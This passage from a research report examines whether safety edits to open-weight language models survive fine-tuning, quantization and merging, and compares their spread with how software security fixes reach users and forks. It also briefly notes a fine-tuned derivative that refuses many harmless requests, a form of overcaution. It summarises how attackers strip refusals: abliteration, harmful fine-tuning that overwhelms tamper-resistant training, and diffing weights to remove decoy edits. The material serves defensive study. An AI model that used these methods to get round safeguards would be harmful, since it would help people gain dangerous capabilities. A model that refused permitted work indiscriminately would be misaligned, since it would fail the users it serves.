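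Comparing the edited model's file with the original also shows which numbers changed, and copying the old ones back removes the decoy. When Muhamed and colleagues themselves tried to locate and disable the decoy neurons without that comparison, they only partly succeeded.

They suggest that hubs and redistributors could apply the edit to the derivatives they distribute, since retraining each one would take too long. The assumption fails for derivatives that people have already downloaded, as it does for Llama. A hub could instead edit each new upload before anyone else can download it, so that only the uploader has the original. Even then, the parent model is usually public, so a criminal who doesn't need Heron-Tax's knowledge of Dutch tax law can strip Heron instead.

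The edit could still stop people who run a standard tool on whatever copy they have and give up when it fails. But it is most useful before release, when the developer also has time for slower, more thorough methods.

### Training a model to resist tampering

Tamper-resistant training is meant to make a model's safeguards withstand fine-tuning, an attack the decoy tests did not include. TAR simulates fine-tuning attacks during training and adjusts the weights so that the model still refuses harmful requests after such an attack. SEAM ties harmful and harmless abilities together, so that training the model to give harmful answers also damages its other abilities.

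Developers often report that such defences withstand thousands or tens of thousands of harmful training examples. According to Casper and colleagues, outside researchers have found that the best ones withstand only several hundred training steps. A step is one small adjustment of the weights and usually uses several examples, so these figures are closer than they look. But even an attack of thousands of steps may take only minutes and cost tens of dollars, and Casper and colleagues conclude that enough fine-tuning can undo any model's safeguards.

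In *TamperBench*, Hossain, Kowal and colleagues (2026) tested 21 models of up to eight billion weights against nine kinds of tampering, searching for the most damaging version of each. They counted only attacks that left the model with at least 90 per cent of its original score on a test of knowledge and reasoning, since a broken model is of little use to an attacker. They rated answers to harmful requests from 0 to 1, with higher scores for more compliant, specific and convincing answers. Every model, including five with published defences, reached at least 0.74 under its worst attack. Early tests on models with 32 and 70 billion weights gave scores of 0.86 to 0.93, so larger models do not seem safer.

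TAR helped a little, lowering the worst score for Llama-3-8B by 0.12. But few people would choose the TAR model over an undefended one, because even before any attack it answered only about 18 per cent of the knowledge questions correctly, against 45 per cent for the undefended model. Part of that loss came from answers in the wrong format, but most came from wrong answers.

Some defences did better against weak attacks. In one test, Hossain and colleagues limited the attack to a short fine-tune on data with 2 per cent harmful examples. A defence called Booster, tuned for that attack, cut the score on Qwen3-8B from 0.56 to 0.07. Under a full-strength attack, the score stayed at 0.82 or higher. Such a defence may be worth having against a careless fine-tuner whose data contains a few harmful examples, but it will not stop someone who wants a harmful model.

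A model that resists fine-tuning can still be vulnerable to attacks that need no training. Kuo, Smith and Yadav (2026), in *Open-Weight LLM Fine-Tuning Defenses are Susceptible to Simple Attacks*, found that TAR and SEAM often failed against such attacks, and that a combined defence reduced the problem but did not solve it.

*Model Immunization Beyond Condition Numbers* (Nguyen, Le and colleagues, November 2026) describes a method meant to slow harmful fine-tuning. Fine-tuning is like walking downhill, where each step reduces the model's error on the attacker's examples. A small step of length ρ reduces that error by about ρ times the steepness of the slope. The method trains a model so that its released weights lie on a plateau, where the slope is small. It also makes the slope change much faster in some directions than in others, which forces an attacker to take short steps to avoid overshooting.

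Earlier work had relied on this unevenness alone. Nguyen and colleagues point out that it proved only an upper limit on the error remaining after a given number of training steps. The error could fall fast even if that limit fell slowly, particularly if the released weights lay on a steep slope. They report that their own method strongly resists harmful fine-tuning with little loss of ordinary ability. But a plateau only delays attackers, who can keep training until the weights leave it. The results also come from the method's developers, and outside tests have often overturned such findings.

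### Safety built into pretraining

A developer can also build safety into pretraining. This costs far more than an edit, since Heron's developer would have to retrain the model from scratch.

In *A Granular Study of Safety Pretraining under Model Abliteration*, Agnihotri, Jakubassa and colleagues (2025) tested how well safety pretraining survives refusal removal. They compared six versions of SmolLM2-1.7B, a small open-weight model, that differed in the safety measures applied to their training data. The version with the fullest recipe lost the fewest refusals. Its recipe kept only safe text, rewrote unsafe passages as educational ones, added tags marking harmful content and included conversations in which the model refuses. A version with only the filtering and rewriting refused the largest number of harmful prompts before removal, but answered many of them afterward. Agnihotri and colleagues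 think the full recipe spreads safety across many internal signals, so an attacker can't remove it by erasing just one.

However, the evidence is thin, because each version was tested on only 50 harmful prompts and all six were the same size. The attack may also have been weak. It removed no refusals from Alibaba's Qwen3, whereas Muhamed and colleagues used the standard removal method to get an undefended Qwen3-8B to comply with 90.7 per cent of harmful requests. The attack did work on several other models, so the differences between the six versions are still informative, but they might disappear under a stronger attack.

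Newer model generations do not consistently resist refusal removal better than older ones. Young compared older and newer releases in five pairs and found that the result depended on the pair, the removal method and the attacker's budget.

Casper and colleagues report that filtering whole scientific fields out of the training data, to keep dangerous knowledge out of a model, gives more durable protection than filtering for toxicity or training the model to refuse. Trying to delete the knowledge afterwards, known as unlearning, works less well. The *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (2026) notes that fine-tuning on as few as ten unrelated examples has broken some of the best unlearning methods.

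Filtering alone can still be easy to reverse. In *DETER*, Glarou and Jaggi (2026) trained models of up to one billion weights from scratch, using medical knowledge as a harmless stand-in for dangerous knowledge. They removed the fifth of the training text with the most medical content. They found that an attacker would need about 100,000 tokens (word fragments) of medical text, roughly the length of a novel, to bring the largest model back to the level of an unfiltered one.

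They then also trained the model to be worse at predicting some of the removed medical text, by taking one step on it in the opposite direction after every 50 ordinary training steps. With this addition, the attacker needed 2.09 million tokens, about twenty times as many as with filtering alone. Unlearning after pretraining raised the requirement by only about half. The advantage of training against the removed text also grew with model size, from three times as many tokens as filtering alone for the smallest model to twenty times for the largest. General ability hardly changed, although the models became somewhat worse at biology, which overlaps with medicine.

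This is one of the more encouraging results of 2026, but it concerns knowledge rather than refusal, in models much smaller than Heron. *DETER* is evidence that developers can make tampering require more training, but the amount in these tests is still very small for an attacker who has suitable texts, since two million tokens is about a hundredth of one per cent of the model's pretraining data.

*Removing Information Content Does Not Certify Tamper Resistance in Open-Weight Models* (2026) argues more generally that removing information from a model's weights does not guarantee high resistance to tampering, because the model may still learn the material quickly. It defines resistance as the number of training updates an attacker needs to bring the model's error on the target material below a chosen level.

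An attacker may not need to train the model. Casper and colleagues describe an experiment in which a model with no knowledge of biological threats could still answer questions about them when the prompt included a relevant text, such as a scientific paper. The usual protection against this is for the model to refuse, but anyone with the weights can try to remove that refusal.

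## How fine-tuning, compression and merging weaken an edit by accident

The tax firm, the redistributor and anyone who merges Heron with another model change its weights for their own reasons, and these changes can weaken or remove the April edit without anyone noticing.

### Fine-tuning

Suppose the tax firm repeats its fine-tuning on the corrected checkpoint. It starts from W₀ + D, where W₀ is the February weights and D is the weight change from the safety edit, and ends with W₀ + D + F, where F is the change from its own training. The sum still contains D, but the model's behaviour depends on the total. The firm's training fitted F to answers about tax and did not account for refusals, so F can cancel the effect of D.

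Han and Takahashi audited public derivatives before trying their safety adapter on them. They started with about 2,700 derivatives of four small models on Hugging Face, picked a few well-documented ones from two of these families, and then added two families of larger models. The table shows how many points the average derivative scored above or below its aligned base.

| Base model | Derivatives | Safety | Cyber | Harmless requests accepted | General ability |
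|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-1B | 8 | −4.9 | −4.8 | +2.6 | −9.5 |
| Qwen3-1.7B | 4 | +0.7 | −2.3 | −20.1 | −9.2 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 4 | +1.4 | −8.4 | −3.8 | −13.4 |
| Qwen3.5-27B | 4 | −2.3 | +0.1 | −3.5 | −8.5 |

The average loss of 4.9 points on Llama-3.2-1B is somewhat misleading. Han and Takahashi count the base model from before post-training among the eight derivatives, although it never had the safety behaviour to lose. It scored 17.5 points below the aligned version, and without it the average loss falls to about 3.1 points. One model's 14.2-point loss accounts for most of that. The remaining six lost 1.3 points on average, and one of them, the Russian-language Vikhr, became 6.2 points safer. Even a stripped model lost only 1.9 points. The aligned version was itself weak at refusing, so its scores on these tests probably had little room to fall.

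On Qwen3-1.7B, safety hardly changed on average, but the derivatives refused many more harmless requests. One model, fine-tuned to call software functions, scored 18.5 points higher on safety, but its acceptance rate for harmless requests fell by 29.7 points. Much of its apparent safety was therefore indiscriminate refusal. Another Qwen derivative scored 13.5 points lower on safety. These averages don't estimate the typical loss across the hub, because Han and Takahashi favoured well-documented models and deliberately included some unsafe ones.

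Controlled experiments on better-aligned models found much larger losses. In *Harmfulness Remains Linearly Decodable While Refusal Behavior Degrades under Benign Fine-Tuning*, Cao, Lyu and colleagues (2026) made 138 fine-tuned versions of eight chat models with 8 to 32 billion weights, using only harmless public data. In 84 of them, the rate of compliance with harmful requests rose by at least ten percentage points. Most runs trained a small adapter on just 1,600 examples.

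The type of training data mattered a lot. Alpaca, a collection of general instructions and answers, weakened refusal in all 21 adapter runs on the seven main models, by a median of 22 points. A similar collection weakened it in 18 of 21 runs, and a collection of programming instructions did so in 15. Mathematics problems and medical exam questions usually changed compliance by only a few points, but the mathematics problems raised OLMo-2-13B's compliance by 23 to 35 points. Full fine-tuning did more damage than adapters. Llama-3.1-8B originally complied with 0.7 per cent of harmful requests. After training on the instruction collections, it complied with 34 to 59 per cent when trained with an adapter and 54 to 84 per cent when all its weights were trained.

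On this evidence, the tax firm would take a greater risk by training Heron on chatty, helpful answers than on exam questions with short solutions. But this pattern doesn't always hold. *Unforgotten Safety* (2025) reports that training on mathematics problems or on a dataset for classifying film reviews also made two older models, Llama-2-7B and Mistral-7B, more likely to comply with harmful requests.

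The effect of fine-tuning also varies by chance. Cao and colleagues repeated each run with three random seeds, which change details such as the order of the examples, and compliance rates differed by a median of 5 points and by as much as 26. *Fine-Tuning Lowers Safety and Disrupts Evaluation Consistency* (2025) found similar instability across 150 checkpoints of two base models, and the measured safety also depended on how randomly the model picked its words during the test. The tax firm will therefore have to test again if it retrains next year, even on the same data.

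To find out what the models had lost, Cao and colleagues also trained a simple classifier for each aligned model to tell harmful requests from harmless ones by the model's internal state, then applied it unchanged to the fine-tuned versions. At the last word fragment of the request, the classifier worked about as well as before in all 138 models, including one that complied with 91.7 per cent of harmful requests. But at the last position before the answer begins, the states for harmful requests had drifted towards those for harmless ones, and in the models with weakened refusal the classifier missed a median of 39 per cent of harmful requests. These models apparently still represented harmful requests as harmful but were less likely to refuse them. That is encouraging for small repairs, which need something already in the model to strengthen.

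These experiments tracked refusals that developers had trained before release. The best evidence on whether a later edit survives fine-tuning comes from edits to facts, not safety. In *Can Fine-Tuning Erase Edits?*, Cheng, Youssef and colleagues (2025) inserted between 100 and 10,000 altered facts into several models and fine-tuned them on unrelated questions, in 254 configurations. On one of their two sets of facts, full fine-tuning cut the edits' success rate by an average of 38 per cent of its starting value, and adapters cut it by about 29 per cent. The loss from full fine-tuning varied widely between models. It was 4.5 per cent on GPT-J and 74 per cent on Llama 2.

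Fine-tuning only the layers that the edit left alone did not protect the edit. On Llama 2 with 1,000 edits, the success rate fell from 100 to 60 per cent. Cheng and colleagues conclude that this is worse than fine-tuning every layer, but their figures for the latter range from 49 to 91 per cent on what appears to be the same set-up, so the comparison is unreliable. They argue that edits are fragile because fine-tuning moves a model's internal states much further than the edit did, and in an almost unrelated direction. The edits that survived had moved those states further than the edits that vanished, so small, precise edits may be most at risk.

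Developers can adapt fine-tuning to protect refusals. *RefusalGuard* (2026) restricts training to preserve the internal pattern that produces refusals. It kept refusal high in tests where ordinary adapter training on harmful data raised Qwen2.5-7B's compliance rate to between 72 and 79 per cent. *Unforgotten Safety* borrows methods from continual learning, which aims to teach a model new tasks without losing old ones. Both require the tax firm to change how it trains. It would be simpler to fine-tune first and add D afterwards, so that no later training weakens it, though the firm would still have to test the combination.

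### Quantization

Quantization weakens an edit by rounding the weights. A 4-bit format lets each weight take one of sixteen values. Suppose the weights in one group run from −0.08 to 0.08. Sixteen evenly spaced values divide that range into fifteen steps of about 0.0107 each.

Suppose the edit raised one of these weights by 0.002. The change survives compression only if it moves the weight past the midpoint between two permitted values. If the weight is equally likely to lie anywhere within a step, the chance of this is 0.002 / 0.0107, or about 19 per cent. Otherwise, the weight rounds to the same value it would have had without the edit. With 8 bits there are 255 gaps between permitted values, so the step shrinks to about 0.0006 and the same edit always moves the weight by three or four steps.

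An edit can largely survive 4-bit rounding even though only 19 per cent of the weights change. Each weight that crosses a midpoint moves by a full step of 0.0107, more than five times the intended 0.002, so the average change across all the weights is still about 0.002. A layer adds up the contributions of thousands of weights, so the rounding errors can largely cancel. If the edit raises 4,096 weights by 0.002 each, the intended total is 8.19. After rounding, about 768 of the weights move, give or take 25, and the total is 8.19, give or take 0.27.

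Smaller edits get less of this protection. If the edit changes only ten weights, there is a one in eight chance that none of them moves. If it raises all 4,096 weights by just 0.0001, about 38 move, give or take 6, which leaves the total uncertain by 16 per cent. Real layers also multiply their weights by uneven inputs and pass the result through many further layers, so only testing the compressed model can show whether a particular behaviour survives.

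Quantization has largely undone some edits. *Catastrophic Failure of LLM Unlearning via Quantization* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2024) examined methods for making a model forget particular books and news articles. With methods that also tried to preserve general ability, the models retained an average of 21 per cent of the unwanted knowledge at full precision and 83 per cent after 4-bit quantization. The averaging argument would not lead us to expect so much of it to return. Zhang and colleagues attribute the return to the small size of the updates. To avoid damaging the rest of the model, these methods use training steps at least thirty times smaller than those used to train Llama-3-8B, so most edited weights round to the same values as the originals.

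*Forgetting Only What Matters* (2026) has since measured this for two common methods applied to a whole model, and found that only 0.7 and 0.9 per cent of the changed weights had moved by half a rounding step or more. More weights than this round to a new value, because a small change is enough for a weight near a midpoint. In the example above, 19 per cent do so although none moves by half a step.

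Compression does not give a model knowledge it never learned. In *Fast Unlearning at Scale via Margin Self-Correction* (2026), 4-bit quantization raised the scores of a model retrained without the unwanted material by at most 2.8 points on any of four measures of that material.

Later work has found several ways to make forgetting survive compression. Zhang and colleagues themselves proposed larger updates to a few selected components, which helped but was hard to tune and could harm the model. *Forgetting Only What Matters* also makes larger changes to chosen layers. *Quantization-Robust Unlearning through the Lens of Retain-Forget Loss Landscapes Interaction* (2026) looks for weights where forgetting holds even if the weights shift somewhat, so rounding is unlikely to undo it. The method in *KUDA* (2026) showed no consistent recovery of knowledge at 8 or 4 bits, though 4-bit compression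 reduced the model's general ability somewhat. But developers have to design and test for this. In the comparison in *DurableUn* (2026), the method that forgot best at full precision was the most fragile under 4-bit rounding.

Unlearning is an unusually delicate kind of edit. Results for ordinary refusal training, which might be expected to hold up better, are mixed. *Quality Is Not a Safety Proxy Under Quantization* (Kadadekar, 2026) compared 51 combinations of model and format across six models. In nine of them, refusal of harmful requests fell by 12 to 68 points while standard measures of text quality stayed level or improved, so a redistributor who checked only text quality would have approved all nine. Seven of the nine used AWQ or GPTQ, two methods that use sample texts to choose how to round the weights. The 68-point drop occurred in a GPTQ version of Llama-3.2-1B, even though its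 main quality score rose by 8.5. Refusal changed by less than three points in files with 5 to 8 bits per weight in GGUF, a format popular for running models on laptops.

Compression can also make a model refuse more. In *Is 4-Bit Quantization More Than Noise to a Chat Model's Safety Behaviour?*, Kaya (2026) fixed the main tests in advance and applied them to three small chat models. The 4-bit Llama-3.2-3B complied with 34.8 per cent of a set of jailbreak prompts, down from 45.0 per cent before compression. It also refused more harmless requests written in the style of a jailbreak, so it had not become better at spotting harm. By contrast, when Kaya supplied the first words of a compliant answer, the 4-bit Qwen2.5-3B continued into harmful content 6.2 percentage points more often than the original. Qwen3-4B showed no significant change.

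To find out why, Kaya built models with fake rounding errors, made by shuffling the real ones or replacing them with random noise of the same size. The fake errors' effects on compliance averaged close to zero. Reversing the sign of the real errors appeared to reverse their effect, and doubling them increased it. The outcome therefore depends on the pattern of errors in each file, which would explain why audits disagree. Kadadekar's AWQ version of Llama-3.2-3B refused harmful requests 23 percentage points less often, while Kaya's AWQ version of the same model showed no significant shift on jailbreaks. The prompts also differed, so the two results do not strictly contradict each other.

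Kaya found no significant shift in any 8-bit version, and so advises using 8 bits where memory allows and testing every 4-bit version against its original. Following this advice, the redistributor would put the medicine questions to both the full-precision and the compressed Heron-Tax. Compression can also help restore safety lost in fine-tuning. *Q-realign* (2026) uses it this way and reports an average harmfulness score of 7.64 per cent, about five points lower than the best rival method. Its main results use 8 bits, however, so they may not apply to the accountant's 4-bit file.

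Another option is to attach D to the compressed model as a 16-bit adapter. The rounding would then leave D intact, but the compressed model would differ slightly from the one the developer made D for. *Composable Interventions for Language Models* (2024) found that compression harms other changes to a model, such as edited facts and unlearning, and that applying the same changes in a different order can give substantially different results.

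### Merging

Merging weakens the edit directly. Averaging the corrected Heron, W₀ + D, with a coding model fine-tuned from the February checkpoint, W₀ + S, gives W₀ + D/2 + S/2, which halves the safety edit. Averaging it with three unedited models from the same checkpoint leaves a quarter of the edit.

Halving the weight difference does not necessarily halve the behaviour, though. Choudhary, Fonseca and colleagues (2026), in *Asymmetric Collapse in Model Merging*, trained one copy of Google's small Gemma-3-1B to refuse jailbreak prompts and another to grade medical requests by how harmful they are. The grading model refused almost no jailbreaks. They merged the two in equal parts by several methods. They made the refusal edit twice, with about 262,000 examples and with 9,000. The figures are percentages of jailbreak prompts refused.

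| | Large refusal edit | Small refusal edit |
|---|---|---|
| Refusal model alone | 88.0 | 77.0 |
| Grading model alone | 0.8 | 0.8 |
| Simple average | 81.1 | 58.8 |
| TIES | 82.2 | 69.2 |
| DARE-TIES | 85.3 | 29.2 |

TIES discards the smallest changes and, where two models change a weight in opposite directions, keeps only the larger change. DARE-TIES first deletes a random share of each model's changes and enlarges the rest. The large edit survived every method, but grading accuracy fell from 77 per cent to at most 13 per cent. In each layer, the edit's weight difference was four to five times the size of the grading model's. The small edit weakened much more, and after DARE-TIES the merged model refused about as often as the original Gemma, whose refusal rate was 28.7 per cent.

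Choudhary and colleagues tested only one small model and one pair of skills, and the small edit was already the weaker one before merging. Still, an edit that changes the weights as little as possible, though otherwise attractive, may be the first to disappear in a merge.

The effect also depends on the model that receives the merge. Ma, Shi and colleagues (2026), in *When Skills Meet Safety*, built 120 merged models by adding another model's weight difference to an aligned base at five strengths. Adding a mathematics skill to Qwen2.5-7B or Llama-3.1-8B, both fairly well aligned, did not raise the harmful-compliance rate. It seemed to lower the rate, but Ma and colleagues traced most of the drop to how they had scored requests for copyrighted text. On Mistral-7B, which already complied with 48 per cent of harmful requests, the same kind of merge raised the rate to between 51 and 65 per cent.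 Adding a stripped model's weight difference raised compliance steadily as the merge strength increased, from 20 to 61 per cent for Qwen and from 17 to 54 per cent for Llama.

Here the choice of merging method barely changed the result, whereas it changed the result by 40 points for Choudhary and colleagues' small edit. This is probably because Ma and colleagues added one difference at a time to an intact base, so no two edits made conflicting changes to the same weights. Heron's April edit would be more vulnerable than Ma and colleagues' edits if someone merged two derivatives and only one of them carried it.

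Some people also merge an aligned model with its own base model to reduce the overconfidence that post-training tends to cause. *Navigating the Alignment-Calibration Trade-off* (2025) tried this with a Gemma and a Qwen model. Safety scores on a toxic-text test fell to about the base models' level, while scores for hazardous knowledge barely changed. The paper argues that merging adds no new risk, because the base model is already public and the merged model is at least as safe. That does not help someone like the accountant, who would never have chosen to run a base model.

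People merging models can take precautions. *Model Merging in the Era of Large Language Models* (2026), a survey, describes methods such as RESTA, which use merging to restore safety lost in fine-tuning. Ma and colleagues propose checking a model before merging it in, by measuring how far its weight difference overlaps with the changes that remove refusals. The check distinguished stripped models from models with ordinary skills added, but only when the stripping recipe was the same one used to build the check. For a simple average, one possible remedy is to add the missing D/2, which gives W₀ + D + S/2, with the edit at full strength. This requires knowing the proportions of the merge and which of the models already carried the edit.

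## How fast security fixes reach software users and forks

A safety edit can't help the accountant until it reaches the laptop, even if it would survive fine-tuning, compression and merging. There is little evidence on how such edits spread between models, but researchers have tracked thousands of security fixes from software developers to users. Their results suggest where Heron's April edit is likely to get stuck.

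### Six steps to an installed fix

For a fix to protect someone, it has to exist, and the person has to learn of it, decide that it matters, test it, install it and not go back to the old version. If p₁ to p₆ are the chances of getting through each step after completing the earlier ones, the chance of ending up protected is

A = p₁ × p₂ × p₃ × p₄ × p₅ × p₆

The weakest step has the most room for improvement. If five of the chances are 95 per cent and one is 50 per cent, A is 39 per cent. Raising the 50 per cent chance to 95 per cent would bring A to 74 per cent, while raising the other five to 100 per cent would bring it to only 50 per cent.

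Hasan, Pan and colleagues (2026) looked for the sources of delay in Maven, a system for sharing Java libraries (code that other programs reuse). In *A Fine-Grained Empirical Study of Upstream Security Events and Downstream Mitigation*, they followed 832 flaws from the libraries where they arose to the projects that used those libraries.

Of the 593 flaws with complete dates, 82 per cent had a fixed release before the flaw appeared in the National Vulnerability Database, a public US catalogue. For the rest, users typically waited weeks or months after publication for a fix. The pattern is similar in npm, a collection of JavaScript libraries, where *Original Sin of npm* (2026) reports that about 10 per cent of flaws were fixed only after publication and 7 per cent still had no fix.

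Users were much slower. Hasan and colleagues could date 1,677 cases in which a project adopted a fix, and 85 per cent of these came after the flaw was public. Half of those late adoptions came more than 88 days after publication.

Most of the delay came before anyone proposed the update. In the most common pattern, a request to update the library appeared a median of 105 days after publication, and the developers made the change the same day. In the next most common, the request appeared after 57.5 days and the developers made the change 6 days later. Hasan and colleagues read a sample of 171 requests and found that only 12 mentioned the flaw. Most projects seem to have received the fix through routine maintenance, and some developers may never have known they needed it.

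These figures cover only 3.8 per cent of the 44,450 cases in which a project used a vulnerable library, and in all of the cases covered, the project eventually adopted the fix. They measure how long adoption took, but not how many projects never adopted the fix or whether those that did kept it.

### Log4Shell and the libraries in between

Research on one famous flaw, Log4Shell, gives a better idea of how many users never install a fix. The Apache Software Foundation disclosed it in December 2021. The flaw was in Log4j, a Java library that programs use to log their activity, and it let attackers run their own code on other people's machines.

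Many developers reacted quickly to the Log4j vulnerability. *Advanced Vulnerability Scanning for Open Source Software* (2026) found that the open-source projects it examined took an average of 5.83 days to issue a patch, excluding four that used an older generation of Log4j. But the first corrected version of Log4j left some configurations vulnerable, so its maintainers had to issue another, and anyone who had promptly installed the first had to update again.

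*Mining for Lags in Updating Critical Security Threats* (2025) reports that 73 per cent of packages using Log4j's core component moved to a later fixed version within three months, and 95 per cent within a year. *Mitigating Persistence of Open-Source Vulnerabilities in Maven Ecosystem* (2023) found much slower progress, with 65 per cent of the affected libraries still vulnerable after three months and half still vulnerable after 308 days. The difference is probably because the second paper's figures include libraries that received Log4j through another library.

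Suppose library A uses Log4j and library B uses A. Over 99 per cent of the dependencies declared in Maven name a single preferred version instead of a range, so A's developers have to publish a new version that uses the fixed Log4j, and then B's developers have to switch to it. Until both have acted, B's users normally keep the flaw, although they can override the version if they know about the flaw. Libraries were still publishing new vulnerable versions 15 months after the disclosure, and 94 per cent of these got Log4j indirectly. The accountant's compressed copy of Heron-Tax depends on the tax firm and the redistributor for fixes in the same way.

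Finished programs were also slow to get the fix. Of 973 GitHub projects that used Log4j's core component, 392 still had a vulnerable version after 15 months. *A Longitudinal Measurement Study of Log4Shell Exploitation from a Reactive Network Telescope* (2026) cites a report in Infosecurity Magazine that about 125,000 servers remained potentially vulnerable in December 2023, two years after the disclosure.

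Less famous flaws often last even longer. By April 2023, 59 per cent of the Maven flaws examined in *Mitigating Persistence* still affected more than half of the libraries downstream of them. Only 9 per cent had disappeared from the latest version of every affected library. A vulnerable component doesn't always put users at risk, because their program may never run the faulty part, but few users can tell whether it does.

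### Automatic updates and the fear of breakage

Dependabot is a GitHub tool that opens update requests automatically. It opens security updates in response to published warnings about a flaw, and version updates for every new release of a library. Hasan and colleagues compared how long projects took to adopt a fixed release with each type of update.

| Dependabot use at the time | Cases | Median days from release to adoption | Adopted after more than 90 days |
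|---|---|---|---|
| None found | 993 | 110.6 | 52.9% |
| Security updates | 542 | 73.2 | 46.9% |
| Version updates | 142 | 10.4 | 31.0% |

Projects that set up version updates may have more careful developers, so the tool probably doesn't account for the whole difference. Still, it acts at the step where Hasan and colleagues found most of the delay. In their sample of requests, projects adopted the fix a median of 9 days after release when a bot made the request and 89 days after release when a person did.

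Developers must add a configuration file to turn on Dependabot's version updates, and few had done so in time. About 78 per cent of the projects used Dependabot at some point, but version updates were on in only 8.5 per cent of cases. Projects that began with security updates and later added version updates took a median of 585 days to do so. This suggests that turning on version updates by default would speed up adoption considerably.

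Someone still has to accept each request. In the projects studied in *Automating Dependency Updates in Practice* (2022), developers accepted about 75 per cent of Dependabot's security requests, though these projects may have been unusually receptive. They took a median of about four hours to accept routine requests and longer to accept security requests.

Developers hesitate to update partly because a new version of a library can break the program that uses it, which is also why they specify exact versions. Choosing versions by hand is difficult. *Mitigating Persistence* examined about 296,000 project files that set their own versions of libraries with known flaws, and found that 72 per cent avoided some flaws but let in others.

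The paper proposes a tool called Ranger, which replaces an exact version with a range of versions that pass compatibility checks, so that fixes within the range arrive automatically. In a simulation of the Log4Shell case, giving such ranges only to libraries that used Log4j directly cut the number of vulnerable library versions by 46 per cent, and extending them through ten levels of indirect use cut it by 90 per cent. The simulation assumed that developers would accept the ranges as soon as the flaw became public, so the reductions would be smaller in practice. But the difference between the two figures gives an idea of how much protection is lost when only direct users adopt the ranges.

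### Android phones and the length of the chain

Google publishes security fixes for Android every month. The phone's manufacturer then adapts and tests them, a mobile carrier may have to approve the result, and the owner installs it. *Deploying Android Security Updates* (Jones, Yen and colleagues, 2020) measured these stages using announcements from the four largest US carriers between August 2015 and December 2019. Manufacturers and carriers added a median of 24 days, and phones then took another 11 days to show the update. That last stage may be much shorter, because the 11-day figure came from visits to a social network that people logged into only about every six days.

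The severity of the flaws generally made no difference to the delay. Acar, Tuncay and colleagues (2024) found in *50 Shades of Support* that the support a phone received mattered more. They collected about 367,000 update records for 599 devices from four manufacturers. The 24-day delay applied only to phones with monthly updates. The delay was 41 days for phones with quarterly updates and 63 days for those with two updates a year. It reached 300 days for some phones that still had official support.

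Supporting many versions of a product adds work at each stage of an update. Samsung has to build and test about 20,000 variations of each update to cover its combinations of device models, countries and carriers. Redistributors who offer an AI model in a dozen compressed formats have a smaller version of this problem, because a safety edit may affect each format differently.

Project Treble was one of Google's efforts to make Android easier to update. Jones and colleagues found that phones with Treble received fixes seven days sooner on average, though the delay was still 19 days. Google can also send fixes for 25 parts of Android through its Play services, without going through the manufacturer or carrier. Similarly, a chat application could fetch small safety edits for Heron's users straight from Heron's developer, but it would attach them to a derivative that the developer may never have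 tested.

After a manufacturer stops supporting a phone, the owner can keep using it but receives no more fixes. Acar and colleagues found that up to 50 critical flaws can accumulate within two years. Derivatives of AI models can also stop receiving fixes when their makers lose interest, usually without an announced end of support.

### Forks that miss the original's fixes

A fork starts as a copy of a software project and then develops separately. Fixes to the original don't reach the fork unless the fork's developers copy them over.

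Lefeuvre, Reux and colleagues (2026), in *Did You Forkget It?*, searched Software Heritage, an archive of public source code, for forks missing security fixes. Most projects record each change as a commit, and a fork shares the commits made before it split off. They marked a fork as potentially vulnerable if its history contained the commit that introduced a flaw but not the one that fixed it. Starting from 7,162 projects with known flaws, they found 2.2 million potentially vulnerable forks, about 1.7 million of which still lacked a fix in their latest version.

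Many of the 1.7 million forks are probably inactive or personal copies that nobody else uses, so Lefeuvre and colleagues narrowed the list to serious flaws in active, popular forks. Because one fork can lack several fixes, they counted pairs of one fork and one flaw.

| Stage | Forks | Pairs |
|---|---|---|
| Latest version seems to lack a fix | 1.7 million | 53.5 million |
| Popular on GitHub | 1,364 | 30,665 |
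| Serious flaw, fork still active | not reported | 1,040 |
| Affected files still present | 86 | 586 |
| Reliable record of the fix, no copied fix detected | 41 | 195 |
| Fix still missing after reading the code | not reported | 135 |

In the other 60 of the 195 pairs, the fork's developers had fixed the flaw another way. The 135 confirmed cases come from few projects, since a single fork accounted for 100 of the pairs. Without that fork and one other outlier, the confirmed share falls from 69 to 60 per cent. Lefeuvre and colleagues checked that the fix was missing but did not test whether an attacker could exploit the flaw.

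They contacted the developers, who replied about 13 pairs and confirmed the flaw in nine. The developers of Sony's Linux fork for its Xperia phones fixed their two flaws within days. Most of the others who replied acknowledged the problem but said they lacked the resources to deal with it.

Neovim, a popular fork of the text editor Vim, does much better than most. *Automating Zero-Shot Patch Porting for Hard Forks* (Pan, Hu and colleagues, 2024) found that Neovim's developers had copied 134 of 175 security fixes made in Vim since 2014. The median delay was 37 days, but more than a quarter of the fixes took over three months. One serious flaw remained in Neovim for 64 days after the flaw was published, although a working demonstration of the attack was already public. Fixes of all kinds were slower, and nearly half took more than 180 days.

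Even Neovim's users get little warning of these flaws. Pan and colleagues found that the public databases listed them only under Vim, so a program that looks up known flaws by software name would miss them in Neovim.

Cryptocurrencies based on Bitcoin's code are often slower to release security fixes, even though a flaw could cost their users money. *BlockScope* (Yi, Fang and colleagues, 2022) checked 16 forks of Bitcoin and Ethereum against 38 security fixes and found 101 unfixed flaws in 13 of them. Of the six Bitcoin forks that had copied enough fixes to measure delays, four had released fewer than 20 per cent of the fixes within 200 days, whereas Bitcoin had released 80 per cent in that time. The Ethereum forks were faster and released half their fixes within about 100 days.

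Andreina, Marson and colleagues (2022), in *Estimating Patch Propagation Times across (Blockchain) Forks*, traced 47 Bitcoin fixes to five forks and also found delays of several months to a few years. Yi and colleagues had rated DigiByte the fastest Bitcoin fork and Dash particularly slow, but Andreina and colleagues found that Dash was often quicker and that DigiByte took 1,089 days to adopt one fix. The two teams chose different fixes and dated them differently, so neither ranking is reliable, but both found long delays in most of the projects.

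Andreina and colleagues also noticed that several fixes often reached a fork on the same day. They think the forks' developers imported newer versions of Bitcoin at regular intervals, along with any fixes they contained. Many of the fixes seem to have arrived through routine updates, as in Maven.

### How well the comparison with models holds

Copying a fix between forks is often hard because the code has changed on both sides. When developers merge changes with Git, the standard tool for recording commits, it reports a conflict if both sides have altered the same lines, and someone has to rewrite the code by hand. Weights have no real equivalent of merging a commit. The tax firm can add Heron's weight difference to Heron-Tax in minutes, but it gets no warning if its fine-tuning has cancelled the edit's effect. Models therefore avoid the delay of rewriting by hand, but adding the difference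 without an error is much weaker evidence that the fix works than a clean Git merge is.

Lefeuvre and colleagues could search millions of forks because each commit has its own identifier, but their prototype was right about only 41 per cent of the pairs until they added a way to detect fixes that developers had copied without noting the source. A weights file contains no commit history, so nobody can count unedited derivatives this way.

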